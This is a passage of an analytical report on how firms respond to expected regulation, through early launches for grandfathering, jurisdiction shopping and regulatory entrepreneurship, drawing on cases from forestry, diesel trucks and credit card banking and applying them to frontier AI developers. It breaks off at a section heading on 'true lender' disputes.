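# Racing Ahead of AI Regulation and Choosing Lenient Jurisdictions

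## How an expected rule changes when and where a firm launches

Governments usually announce a rule long before anyone has to obey it. A draft law may circulate for years and change along the way, and the final text often sets a later date for its duties to begin. A company that expects a costly rule can release its product before that date, or do the work in a state or country that the rule does not reach. Both practices are old, and scholars have studied them in forestry, fishing, finance and tax. People now worry that artificial intelligence companies will do the same, particularly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

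Public debate about how firms respond to expected rules often confuses what companies threaten, what they do, and why they do it. A company may threaten to leave and then stay, or leave for reasons that have little to do with the rule it complained about. A launch just before a deadline may be an attempt to qualify for an exemption, or it may fall on the date the engineers had always planned.

### Four responses to an expected rule

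A firm that sees an unwelcome rule coming can launch early, move, withhold the product or lobby.

Pre-emptive launch means releasing, building or registering something earlier than planned because a rule is coming. The usual benefit is grandfathering, in which lawmakers exempt what already exists when the rule takes effect, either permanently or for a set time. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) traces the term to southern US states in the late 1800s, which used literacy tests and poll taxes to keep Black citizens from voting but exempted anyone whose grandfather had voted. In a modern rule, the cut-off date determines which products count as existing. If the exemption is temporary, the grace period is the time after that date during which existing products need not yet comply.

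Moving is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing an activity's location or legal form so that a lighter rule applies while the activity stays much the same. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, gives examples of both. After litigation in the Netherlands, the founders of the file-sharing service Kazaa sold the application to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law. The ride-hailing company Uber relied on legal form, classing its drivers as contractors and so avoiding the costs of employing them. Jurisdiction shopping covers only the choice of location, and firms can choose among states or licensing authorities as well as countries. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that AI developers may pick whichever national "sandbox" (a scheme in which a regulator supervises trials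 of new products) looks least strict. They could do that while remaining under EU law.

A firm that withholds a product from a strict market gives up its sales there. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, uses the term "regulatory flight" for the choice not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. Despite the name, nothing has to move elsewhere, and people in the stricter region may go without the technology.

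Firms also lobby to change the rule itself, and this overlaps with their other responses, since a threat to move or withhold a product is also an argument against the rule. Governments listen to such threats. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes states competing through their AI, privacy and intellectual-property rules, and companies acting strategically within that competition, sometimes by trying to capture the rule-making. The interviews in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) suggest that some firms do more than the law requires partly to persuade regulators that self-regulation is enough.

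### Growing too big to ban

Some companies combine early launch and lobbying in one strategy, which *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) named regulatory entrepreneurship. It means building a business whose plan depends significantly on getting the law changed. It differs in degree from ordinary corporate lobbying, which mostly protects a business that is already legal, as when US carmakers fight fuel-efficiency standards. A regulatory entrepreneur starts a business that the law forbids, or may forbid, and plans to get the law changed.

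In an earlier draft of the article, Barry and Pollman (2016) describe firms that rely on speed. They enter a market without asking permission and try to become so popular that a ban would hurt the politician who imposed it. Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand in San Francisco, its first city. At times it cut fares so far that it paid for part of the ride, which is odd as ordinary business but gave Uber many users who would complain if anyone took the service away. When Mayor Bill de Blasio tried to restrict the company in New York in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its riders the contact details of the official involved and hired a team of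 lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

This kind of popularity can fade. Pollman reports that London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, though a court restored it the next year with conditions, and that in 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about 23% on average. But Uber had already gained three more years of growth in New York, the largest taxi market in the United States. It is unclear how often the strategy works, because Barry and Pollman offer case histories, mostly of firms that became famous. One of their less famous cases is a group that spent over $20 million on a failed Ohio ballot measure that would have given its backers the sole right to grow recreational marijuana.

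Regulatory entrepreneurship differs from arbitrage, in which a firm takes the laws as they are and looks for a more lenient one. Uber could do this with employment law because it could at least credibly claim that its drivers fit an existing category. It could not do this with taxi law, which was unfavorable to its business nearly everywhere and left too few lenient jurisdictions to choose from. A regulatory entrepreneur also does not need a written exemption because, as Barry and Pollman point out, a regulator's credible promise not to enforce the law is as good for the firm as an amendment.

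### When launching early pays

Consider a firm deciding whether to bring a launch forward. Let p be the chance that the rule arrives and exempts early launches, S the compliance cost that the exemption would save, and R the cost of rushing, such as skipped testing, overtime or a thinner product. If the firm cares only about expected money, racing pays when

p × S > R

Suppose that p is 0.6, S is $10 million, R is $4 million and the exemption is permanent. The expected saving is $6 million, which is $2 million more than the cost of rushing, so the firm races. It has a 60% chance of ending up $6 million ahead and a 40% chance of losing $4 million. With the same S and R, racing loses money on average if p is below 0.4.

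The probability p is the product of two estimates, the chance that a rule arrives and the chance that such a rule exempts early launches. If the firm puts these at 80% and 75%, p is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If a rule is certain to arrive but will exempt nothing, p is zero. The firm might still hurry to get a few months of sales before the duties begin, but that saving is small and temporary. Most of the incentive to launch early therefore comes from the exemption, and a firm can raise p itself by gaining enough loyal users to become too big to ban.

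*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) describes a related trade-off, using a two-period model in which a landowner decides whether to keep or destroy habitat that might attract a protected species. Destroying the habitat costs money, and developing the land earlier than planned has its own cost. The enforcing agency cannot act until the species lives on the land, so the owner always moves first. Developers of new products often have the same advantage, because nobody can enforce a rule before it takes effect.

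Rules that hand out rights in proportion to past activity probably give firms a stronger incentive to act early than an all-or-nothing exemption for existing products does, because every extra unit of activity now increases the firm's later allowance. For example, farmers who expect the state to divide groundwater rights by past use have a reason to pump more than is profitable today. Costello and Grainger call this a "race for allocation". In their model, firms that expect such a rule pollute or extract more before it begins than they would if they expected no regulation. Costello and Grainger also simulate a hypothetical market in high-seas fishing rights, using tracking data on 4,898 fishing firms, and find lower fish stocks and lower welfare than with no regulation. Their only real case is an anecdote about the EU, which announced its emissions trading scheme in 2001 and based the 2005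 permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004. This may have led firms to emit more in those years.

Legislators can try to discourage racing by rewarding only activity from before a rule is announced. Nash (2009), in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, argues that this works until firms learn to expect it, after which they may start racing before any announcement.

Some firms that expect a rule instead comply ahead of time. One interviewee in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* said the company already followed a much stricter standard than the law required, in case the law changed. Generous exemptions make early compliance less likely. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental cases, finds that preferential treatment for existing users removes their incentive to cut back before a regulation arrives.

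### When moving pays

Moving to a more lenient jurisdiction is worthwhile only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the move plus the profit from customers the firm loses by moving. Pollman takes a similar condition from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, who calls such planning rational as long as the regulatory savings outweigh the added transaction costs. But a firm can meet this condition on paper and still gain nothing, because the rule may apply where the product is sold, regardless of where the firm is based.

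Whether moving changes the rules a firm faces depends on the jurisdictional hook, the fact that brings the firm under a rule. This may be where the firm is based, where the work is done, or where the customers are. Under a home-state rule, the law or licence of the seller's own place governs its sales elsewhere, so a seller that moves changes the rule for all its customers. Under a market-access rule, the law of the customer's place governs, wherever the seller is based. The EU's AI Act contains a hook of this second kind. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a passage of the Act's preamble that extends it to AI providers in other countries when they intend people in the Union to use their systems' output.

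The firm from the earlier example puts the chance of the rule at 80%, and compliance would cost $10 million, so a move that escapes the rule entirely has an expected saving of $8 million. The chance of an exemption doesn't matter here, because a firm that has left does not need one. If moving costs $5 million and loses customers worth $2 million, the firm gains $1 million by going. Now suppose that half of the compliance cost comes from serving customers in the regulated market, and that the rule covers those customers wherever the firm is based. The expected saving falls to $4 million, and the firm stays where it is.

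Facebook's preparation for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that took effect in 2018, shows that a firm can switch jurisdictions without physically moving. According to Pollman, the company changed its terms and conditions so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. The Irish office stayed open. The change could work only for users outside Europe, since the regulation also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

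Other activities fall in between. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines initial coin offerings, in which a project sells new crypto-tokens to the public over the internet. It argues that issuers could shift to Europe cheaply when US enforcement risk rose in July 2017, though it allows for other explanations. Companies with offices, laboratories and thousands of staff would pay much more to move. Pollman argues that firms don't exploit gaps and differences in law more often because they cannot take one lenient rule without also taking the rest of the place's law, its engineers and its investors. Amazon moved its drone research from the United States to Canada and Britain when American permits were slow. But when many cities offered it lucrative deals to host its second headquarters, it chose Washington and New York, two of the most expensive areas in the country, and then dropped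 New York after a public outcry. A prediction that a company "will leave" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which part of the company would move.

### What would count as evidence

If firms race for an exemption, launches should bunch just before the cut-off date and often dip afterwards, because the launches that firms brought forward are missing later. For example, if an industry releases ten products a month and three firms each bring a launch forward by a month to beat the date, the count rises to thirteen and then falls to seven. Someone who compares only those two months could conclude that the rule cut launches by nearly half, although the total is still twenty. Bunching without a dip is harder to interpret, because firms may have rushed out products they would otherwise never have released, or may have planned those dates anyway.

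Comparisons between firms are more informative than the total. The rush should be strongest where the burden is heaviest, because S is largest there. It should also grow with the chance of regulation, which is the comparison Lueck and Michael make between landowners. There should be no rush for products that gain no exemption by launching early. If their launches bunch just as much, the exemption is probably not the reason.

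Relocation calls for similar checks. If an expected rule caused firms to move, activity should fall in the place with the new rule and rise somewhere with a lighter one soon after the rule became likely, and the firms with the most to save should move the most. It also matters what moved, because a firm that changes its registered address but keeps its staff where they are may achieve regulatory arbitrage without any loss of industry.

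Even when behaviour clearly changes before a law does, the cause can be uncertain. In *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, Malani and Reif (2015) consider anticipation a reasonable explanation if people look ahead, can find out what is coming and gain by acting early. In the case they study, the supply of doctors rose well before US states reduced doctors' legal exposure by capping punitive damages. The estimated effect of the caps is 1.1% more doctors in a model that ignores anticipation, and 1.5% to 2.6% more in models that include it. The first estimate is lower because doctors who acted early had already raised the number before the caps.

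Malani and Reif do not claim that the data prove anticipation. States might have adopted the caps in response to the supply of doctors, or for a reason connected with it, and the graph would look the same. Such reverse causation is very plausible with new technology, where a burst of launches can alarm legislators into writing a rule. Press coverage can at least establish that firms knew a rule was coming. Malani and Reif found newspaper discussion of the reforms years before states adopted them. Internal schedules, if public, can show whether a launch date moved.

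### Competitors' releases and the value of waiting

The main rival explanation for a hurried launch is competition. A company may rush because another company is about to release something similar, and it would have done so without any rule. Barry and Pollman acknowledge that this applies to regulatory entrepreneurs too, since fast growth is valuable to almost any business, apart from its effect on politicians. If companies are rushing because of competition, their releases should follow competitors' releases, even in markets without the rule and for products that gain no exemption. Launches should instead cluster around the cut-off date if companies are rushing to qualify for the exemption, and should shift if the legislature postpones that date. A postponement is therefore probably the closest thing to an experiment on this subject, provided that firms hear of it early enough to change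 their plans.

Launches can also cluster just after a rule takes effect, for reasons unrelated to either kind of race. Where firms need approval, launch dates can depend on when the regulator grants it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report that eleven companies had received approval to offer generative AI services to the public in China by September 4, 2023, less than a month after the country's rules for such services came into force.

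An expected rule can also slow firms down. *To Build or Not to Build?* lists uncertainty about how to interpret emerging regulation among the factors that may hamper AI development. The simple timing condition leaves this out because it counts the cost of rushing as the only possible loss from launching early. In the running example, there is also a 20% chance that the rule arrives and exempts nobody. Suppose the firm would then have to spend $15 million rebuilding its product, which it could have avoided by waiting for the final text. That adds an expected $3 million to the cost of racing, bringing it to $7 million. The expected saving is only $6 million, so the firm waits. An interviewee in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* reasoned similarly about going beyond current law, saying that whatever the company did might turn out to conflict with the future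 rule.

The same draft law can thus lead a firm to launch sooner if its product is cheap to alter, and lead a competitor to launch later if its product is more expensive to alter. Their combined launches may show no change around the cut-off date even though both firms changed their plans.

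## Landowners and truck buyers who acted before a rule took effect

Forestry and trucking offer better evidence of people acting before a rule takes effect than the technology industry does. Thousands of owners face similar decisions, and records of what they did go back decades.

### Why an old pine became a liability

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm a protected animal, and regulators and the Supreme Court have read "harm" to include damaging its habitat. The ban applies only where the animal lives, so the owner of a forest that would suit a protected bird but has none yet may cut down every tree.

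The red-cockaded woodpecker made this distinction expensive for owners of southern pine. The bird usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, but uses trees aged 40 to 70 where older ones are scarce. Federal guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony (a breeding pair, its young and a few helpers). Lueck and Michael cite estimates that a colony on 200 acres of mature pine cost the owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. Owners could avoid the risk by cutting their pines before they grew old. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner known for his dispute with the government, began cutting his trees at 40 years instead of 80.

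To see whether other owners did the same, Lueck and Michael gauged how likely each forest was to attract woodpeckers. The birds travel up to about 15 miles to find new habitat or a mate, so the two economists counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina. Government surveyors had visited each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners had harvested 385 of them between the visits. The economists controlled for the age, species and value of the timber, the productivity of the site and the type of owner.

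A 50-year-old stand of trees with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of being harvested over the period. With seven colonies nearby, the average for the thinly populated counties, the chance was 44.3%. With 171, the average for the Sandhills region where most of the birds live, it was 50.9%. The same increase from few colonies to many lowered the age at which owners cut their trees by 2.5 years on the 10-mile count and 3.3 years on the 15-mile count. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut slightly sooner. They think it more plausible that a few owners changed their plans a lot, since the average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

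The comparison has weaknesses. The 5-mile count had no statistically significant effect, although the nearest birds should worry an owner most. Lueck and Michael suggest that owners of some of the plots closest to colonies were already barred from cutting. The estimates for the wider circles are only about twice their standard errors, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The high counts come mostly from the Sandhills, so anything else that made owners there cut sooner would be mistaken for an effect of the woodpeckers. The study used one average timber price for the whole region and had no data on the distance to sawmills.

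A second study, which used different data, makes the finding more credible. *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (Adler 2008), a critical review of the Act, reports that the economist Daowei Zhang found owners 25% more likely to cut if they knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile. These owners were also more likely to clear-cut than to take selected trees. Zhang measured what owners believed, which is closer to the theory than a count of colonies they may not have known about.

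Adler also describes a survey of landowners in the range of a protected mouse in Wyoming and Colorado. After the government listed the species, some owners improved its habitat and others damaged it, and the researchers judged that the improvements offset the damage. Many owners also refused to let biologists look for the mouse on their land, which made it harder for the government to know where the rule should apply.

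### A habitat map near Tucson

Months before any restrictions took effect, the government published a map of the Arizona land it proposed to protect for the cactus ferruginous pygmy owl. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) compared how quickly owners near Tucson developed land inside the mapped habitat with how quickly they developed similar land outside it. In the paper's preferred estimate, owners developed the habitat land about a year earlier.

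The government did not choose the mapped land at random, so habitat parcels might have been in the path of Tucson's suburbs anyway. Two other findings make that explanation less likely. Development sped up right after each of several events that should have alarmed owners of habitat, and ordinary suburban growth would not be expected to match those dates. Habitat parcels also lost value when the map came out, whereas higher demand from developers should have raised their price.

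Land prices can also reveal expectations about rules that do not yet apply to the land. The economists Bošković and Nøstbakken studied land prices around changing regulatory boundaries and estimate that anticipation raised the welfare cost of a land-use policy by a quarter. An analysis that ignored anticipation would have understated that cost by nearly half.

Lange and Liu (2013), in *Land development restrictions and preemptive action*, explain why a stricter rule can lead to more building before it begins. Development is irreversible, so undeveloped land has an option value, meaning the value of being free to decide later with better information. In their model, an owner builds now if

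V > U + O(τ)

where V is the value of building now, U is what the undeveloped land earns in the meantime, and O is the option value. The term τ is the cost that the rule will add to building later. As τ rises, O falls, and waiting becomes less attractive.

Suppose building now is worth $100,000. If the owner waits, the land earns $10,000 from farming, and building later will be worth either $140,000 or $60,000, with equal chances. Keeping the land as a farm would then be worth $50,000. If no rule is expected, waiting is worth $110,000 on average, so the owner waits. Now suppose a rule will add $30,000 to the cost of building later. The owner would then build later only if building turned out to be worth $140,000 before the added cost. Waiting is now worth $10,000 plus half of $110,000 plus half of $50,000, or $90,000 on average, so the owner builds at once. In this example, the owner builds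 early whenever the expected added cost is above $10,000.

### Truck sales before the 2007 diesel standards

In 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set much stricter limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from new heavy diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year. Trucks already on the road were exempt. The EPA expected the rule to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs, while industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Some analysts advised trucking firms to buy early.

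Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for a rush in monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category, from 1991 to 2015. They compared each month's sales with a prediction based on economic output, oil prices, the calendar year and the season. In the seven months before July 2007, when they date the start of the rule, sales were about 4,000 to 4,450 trucks a month higher than predicted, or roughly 30% of an average month's sales. In the seven months afterwards, sales were about 4,700 to 5,200 a month lower than predicted. The rise and the fall are statistically indistinguishable in size, so on this estimate, buyers would otherwise have made essentially all of the extra purchases later.

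That balance is weaker evidence than it looks. The model adjusts separately for each calendar year, which forces the unexplained sales within any year to sum to zero. Because July is in the middle of the year, an unexplained surplus in early 2007 must be offset by a deficit later that year, whatever its cause. The problem is smaller in the version with the higher figures, which estimates the rush and the dip together with everything else. The yearly adjustment would also hide a rush spread evenly over 2006.

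Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins chose seven months after looking at the pattern in the data, and the results change with the window. With five months on each side, the rise is only 2,248 trucks a month and the fall is 9,507. With six months, the rise is 7,376 and the fall is 4,005. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the rule from that of oil prices, which rose 66% during 2007. They also had no comparison group, because Canada adopted the same standards at the same time, Mexico followed a model year later, and car sales respond differently to the economy.

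In *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales*, Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022) compared medium and heavy trucks with cars and light trucks. Three environmental groups commissioned the study, which disputes the claim that emission rules disrupt the truck industry. Taking January 2007 as the start of the rule, they found that sales of medium and heavy trucks were 38% higher than expected in the six months before, but did not fall significantly in the six months after. They conclude that something other than the rule caused the rise, because early buying should have reduced later sales. They found no effect on manufacturing jobs.

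Their results for Class 8 trucks alone look more like a rush. Sales were 45% above expectations in the twelve months before January 2007 and 23% below in the twelve months after. Freeman and colleagues are still sceptical, partly because sales fell mainly in the second half of 2007, leaving a gap of about six months. Delivery times may explain some of that gap. They note that a truck typically arrives two to six months after it is ordered, and that dealers could still deliver 2006 models in 2007.

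They also review four earlier studies of the 2007 standards. Besides Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, these are by Harrison and LeBel of the consultancy NERA, by contractors for the EPA, and by ACT Research, a company that forecasts truck sales. The estimates vary widely:

| Study | Assumed start of the rule | Sales before | Sales after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and LeBel (2008) | January 2007 | 119,000 more over 24 months | 183,000 fewer over 24 months |
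| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | July 2007 | about 31,000 more over 7 months | about 37,000 fewer over 7 months |
| EPA contractors (2021) | January 2007 | no rise found | 15% fewer over 6 months |
| ACT Research (2022) | April 2007 | 147,000 more over 21 months, including medium trucks | not estimated |
| Freeman and colleagues, Class 8 only | January 2007 | 45% more over 12 months | 23% fewer over 12 months |

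Harrison and LeBel's figures are probably far too high. They compared actual sales with a forecast of steady 2% annual growth, so they attributed both the 2005–06 boom and the 2008 recession to the rule.

The recession is the most serious problem for all of these studies. According to Freeman and colleagues, heavy-truck sales have begun to fall well before every US recession since the early 1970s, so some of the drop in 2007 might have happened without any new standard. The boom could also have another cause. In *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic Just a Bunch of Hot Air*, the Union of Concerned Scientists attributes it to investment that firms had put off after the recession of the early 2000s. The Union was one of the three groups that paid for the study.

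Reports from the time nevertheless indicate that some early buying probably happened before 2007, but the data do not show whether it involved 30,000 trucks or several times as many. Work Truck's *New emissions rules promise disruption in truck sales* reported that monthly orders for Class 8 trucks reached a record 43,100, which experts attributed partly to early buying. Kenny Vieth of ACT Research forecast that production would reach 358,000 in 2006 and then fall by 42%. When the 2022 study appeared, Vieth dismissed it as nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022).

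Comparing types of truck helps only a little. In FleetOwner's *Light/Medium Market*, a supplier of lighter trucks said he saw no big rush because his customers buy trucks when they need them, whereas for haulage firms the truck is the business. But Freeman and colleagues found no significant difference between the heaviest and medium trucks in 2006, and a difference appeared only in 2007, when sales of the heaviest fell further.

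There is less evidence that buyers rushed to beat other deadlines. A court settlement brought the EPA's 2004 standards forward to October 2002, and Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, found that US and Canadian truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before. But Freeman and colleagues found that US sales were 21% lower than expected in the same six months. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong effect in 1998, 2002 or 2010, and suggest that the 2007 rule was different because it was the most expensive and required unfamiliar technology. Sales also did not change significantly before the 2014 greenhouse gas standards. The theory predicts this, because trucks that meet those standards use less fuel, which repays the buyer.

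Stricter nitrogen oxide limits for the 2027 model year may provide another test. In March 2025, the EPA said it was re-evaluating them, and Clean Trucking expected this to reduce early buying (*EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy*, 2025). The same article describes a coming tariff that could add more than $30,000 to the price of a heavy truck, which gave buyers another reason to hurry. It may be difficult to separate the tariff's effect on early buying from that of the limits. One forecaster in Heavy Duty Trucking still expected a modest rush in the second half of 2026.

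### Moving an action forward or adding to it

An expected rule can lead people to do something sooner, or to do something they would otherwise never have done. Truck buyers before 2007 seem mostly to have bought sooner, but this was not harmless. A firm that buys in December instead of the following August still buys only one truck, but that truck is exempt from the rule and keeps its old engine for as long as it runs.

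The effect on pollution is less clear. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, early purchases push down freight rates, which drives some of the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) finds that early buying before 2007 made almost no difference to emissions in 2022. The EPA's largest error was assuming that owners would scrap old trucks sooner than they did. Over fifteen years, emissions seem to have depended much more on how long owners kept their exempt trucks than on how many they rushed to buy.

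Cutting pines early did damage even though most of them would eventually have been cut for timber. An owner who always cuts at 40 years never has a 70-year-old tree, so the land never becomes good nesting habitat. Lueck and Michael estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres of pine over the survey period, which could have housed 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies under ideal conditions. They could not determine whether the Act harmed the bird overall, because it also stopped logging where woodpeckers already lived.

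Adler argues that faster development also leads to more development in total, because land that is still empty can be protected later. List and colleagues measured only the timing, so their result does not show whether the total rose. In other cases, owners seem more clearly to have destroyed what they would otherwise have left alone. In 2006, after the government published a map of woodpecker clusters around Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, the town issued 368 logging permits in eight months but few building permits, so many owners were apparently clearing land they had no immediate plan to use. When the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times a normal year's total within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. It seems unlikely that all of them had been planning to drain that land anyway.

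### How software differs from trees and trucks

A landowner who fells a forest needs no exemption, because without old pines there will be no woodpeckers and nothing for the rule to restrict. The truck buyer does need an exemption, but it covers that particular truck for as long as the truck lasts. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has much weaker protection. Because the company can change or withdraw the model at any time, a regulator can order it to do so, and launching early gains the company little unless the law exempts existing models. A company that lets anyone download its model's files is in a position closer to the landowner's, because it cannot recall the copies.

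A software company that can repair its product later also risks less by rushing than the Tucson landowner, who gives up the chance to build something better once the first house is standing. But software goes out of date much faster than a truck, so an exemption for one version of a model may be worth only a few months of sales unless it also covers updates. An exemption that covers updates could be worth far more than a truck's, because one exempt model can serve millions of customers, while each additional exempt truck requires another purchase.

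The truck buyers and most of the landowners were also too small to influence the rule, so they had little to gain by acting early except the exemption or the freedom to build. A large AI company may hope that an early launch will also change the law. There are also very few such companies. Even with more than a thousand plots, Lueck and Michael could only barely detect a difference of about seven percentage points. There might be only a few dozen AI releases around a given deadline, so an effect of that size on them would be practically impossible to detect.

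## Lenders that chose the state whose interest rules they would follow

US states have long used usury laws to cap the interest on consumer loans. Federal law applies a home-state rule, under which a bank follows the cap of its own state, wherever the borrower lives. Since a bank can make the same loan from almost anywhere, it can choose its cap by choosing its home state.

### A Nebraska bank with customers in Minnesota

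The rule dates from the National Bank Act of 1864, which allows a national bank (one with a federal charter) to charge whatever interest is legal in the state where it is "located". Credit cards made that word valuable, since a bank could now lend by post to people who never visited it. The dispute over its meaning reached the US Supreme Court in *Marquette Nat. Bank v. First of Omaha Svc. Corp* (1978).

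The First National Bank of Omaha, in Nebraska, was signing up credit card customers in Minnesota. Nebraska allowed 18% a year on the first $999.99 of an unpaid balance and 12% on the rest. Minnesota allowed only 12%, plus an annual fee of up to $15. Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis, which charged a $10 fee, sued, saying it was losing customers to the Omaha bank.

Marquette charged a lower interest rate but was losing customers to Omaha, which had no annual fee and charged no interest on purchases if the customer paid in full each month. Someone who owed $800 all year would pay $144 at Omaha or $106 at Marquette, including Marquette's annual fee. Anyone who owed less than about $167 on average would pay less at Omaha.

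The Court ruled unanimously for the Omaha bank. Justice William Brennan reasoned that the bank was located in Nebraska because its charter named Omaha and it assessed applicants, issued cards, honoured sales slips and collected payments there. Minnesotans had always been free to travel to Nebraska and borrow at Nebraska rates, and now they could do so by post. Brennan added that if a bank's location depended on where each customer used the card, no bank could be certain which state's limit it had to follow.

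Marquette and Minnesota objected that "exporting" rates in this way would cripple state usury laws. Brennan accepted that it might weaken those laws, but told the objectors to take their complaint to Congress. He noted in his opinion that the House of Representatives first passed the 1864 law with a single maximum interest rate of 7% for all national banks, which would have left the banks nothing to gain by choosing a state.

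After *Marquette*, a national bank could raise the interest rate limit for all its customers by moving its lending to a lenient state. Sellers whose licences are valid across the EU have a similar reason to choose a lenient home country.

### Citibank's move to Sioux Falls

Omaha had used the rate of its home state, but Citibank, based in New York, looked for a state with a better one. Gigafact (2025) reports that card companies were losing money in the 1970s because most states capped their rates. New York refused to help, and federal rules barred a bank from setting up in another state unless the legislature there invited it. According to *The ascendancy of the credit card industry*, local bankers had always prevented such invitations. Citibank's chief executive, Walter Wriston, promised South Dakota's governor, Bill Janklow, 400 jobs if the state's legislature quickly invited the bank.

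South Dakota's legislature voted almost unanimously in March 1980 to invite Citibank, according to PaymentsJournal's *South Dakota*. The state was already abolishing its usury limits to stimulate the economy, so Citibank's offer was probably more of a reason for the invitation than for abolishing the limits.

Citibank kept its headquarters in New York but moved its card business to a new South Dakota subsidiary. The subsidiary promptly raised interest rates from 12–18%, depending on the balance, to 19.8% on all balances, and added a $20 annual fee. South Dakota may also have offered cheaper staff and offices, but those alone would not have let the bank charge New Yorkers 19.8%. This is one of the clearest cases of a firm moving because of a rule, since New York kept its cap and the card business raised its rates above that cap after leaving.

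Other banks followed, including First National Bank of Omaha, which had won its case under Nebraska's interest limit and now moved card operations to a state with no limit. The Minneapolis Fed's *Credit Card Banking in the Ninth District* counted nine specialist credit card banks in the district in 1997. Eight were in South Dakota, although the district also includes Minnesota, which had about six times as many people.

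The number of jobs that moved is harder to determine. Gigafact reports that Citi, Wells Fargo and First PREMIER now employ up to 5,000 people in Sioux Falls. That figure overstates how many jobs moved, because First PREMIER is a local company and much of the hiring came later. But it suggests that the state got far more than the 400 jobs it was promised.

Several other states wrote laws to attract card banks. Delaware removed its rate limits in 1981 and drew large New York banks. By 1988 the Chicago Fed was warning states that they would lose jobs that were difficult to win back if they did not keep their banking rules competitive. The historian Sean Vanatta concludes in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that the relocations "effectively nullified" state usury regulation across the country.

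A home-state rule encourages this because people in other states bear most of the cost when a state relaxes its law. South Dakota had about 0.3% of the US population in 1980, so nearly all the people who would pay the higher interest lived elsewhere and could not vote there, while the new jobs and tax revenue stayed in the state. New York could keep its cap, but the cap no longer protected New Yorkers from a bank in Sioux Falls and could only put banks that remained in New York at a disadvantage.

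### How an online lender uses a bank's location

Citibank had to build an operation in Sioux Falls, but an online lender can get much the same result through a contract with a bank. A lender that is not a bank normally has to obey the interest cap in each borrower's state. State-chartered banks are exempt because the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 gave them the same power to export rates as national banks. The Congressional Research Service's *En Banc Tenth Circuit to Consider Scope of DIDMCA Opt-Out Provision* (2026) explains that Congress wanted state-chartered banks to be able to compete with national banks.

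The online lender therefore finds a partner bank in a state such as Utah, where borrower and lender can agree on almost any rate. In a typical arrangement, the lender runs the website and finds the customers. The bank approves each loan under criteria the two have agreed on, pays out the money, and sells most of the loan to the lender a few days later. The lender collects the payments, and the bank keeps a fee or a small share. Critics call this "rent-a-bank" lending.

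Oregon has capped consumer finance loans at 36% since 2007. *Federal Judge to Weigh Whether Oregon Can Stop Out-of-State Lenders* (Megaw, 2026) reports that state regulators found more than 31,000 loans above the cap since 2020, worth at least $61 million, and that some carried annual rates over 100%. That works out to a little under $2,000 per loan.

Suppose someone in Oregon borrows $2,000 and repays it in twelve equal monthly instalments, with no fees. The table compares Oregon's cap with two rates that a partner bank in Utah could charge. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, attributes the higher rate, 199%, to some loans from out-of-state banks.

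| Rule that applies | Annual rate | Monthly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's cap | 36% | $201 | $411 |
| Utah, at 100% | 100% | $270 | $1,240 |
| Utah, at 199% | 199% | $394 | $2,730 |

At 100% interest, the partnership brings in $829 more than Oregon's cap would allow on the same loan. The online lender can pay the bank part of that and still earn much more than it would under the cap, though some of the extra interest will cover customers who default. The lender's staff and servers stay where they were, so the bank's share is most of the cost of switching to another state's interest rules.

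### Who is the true lender?

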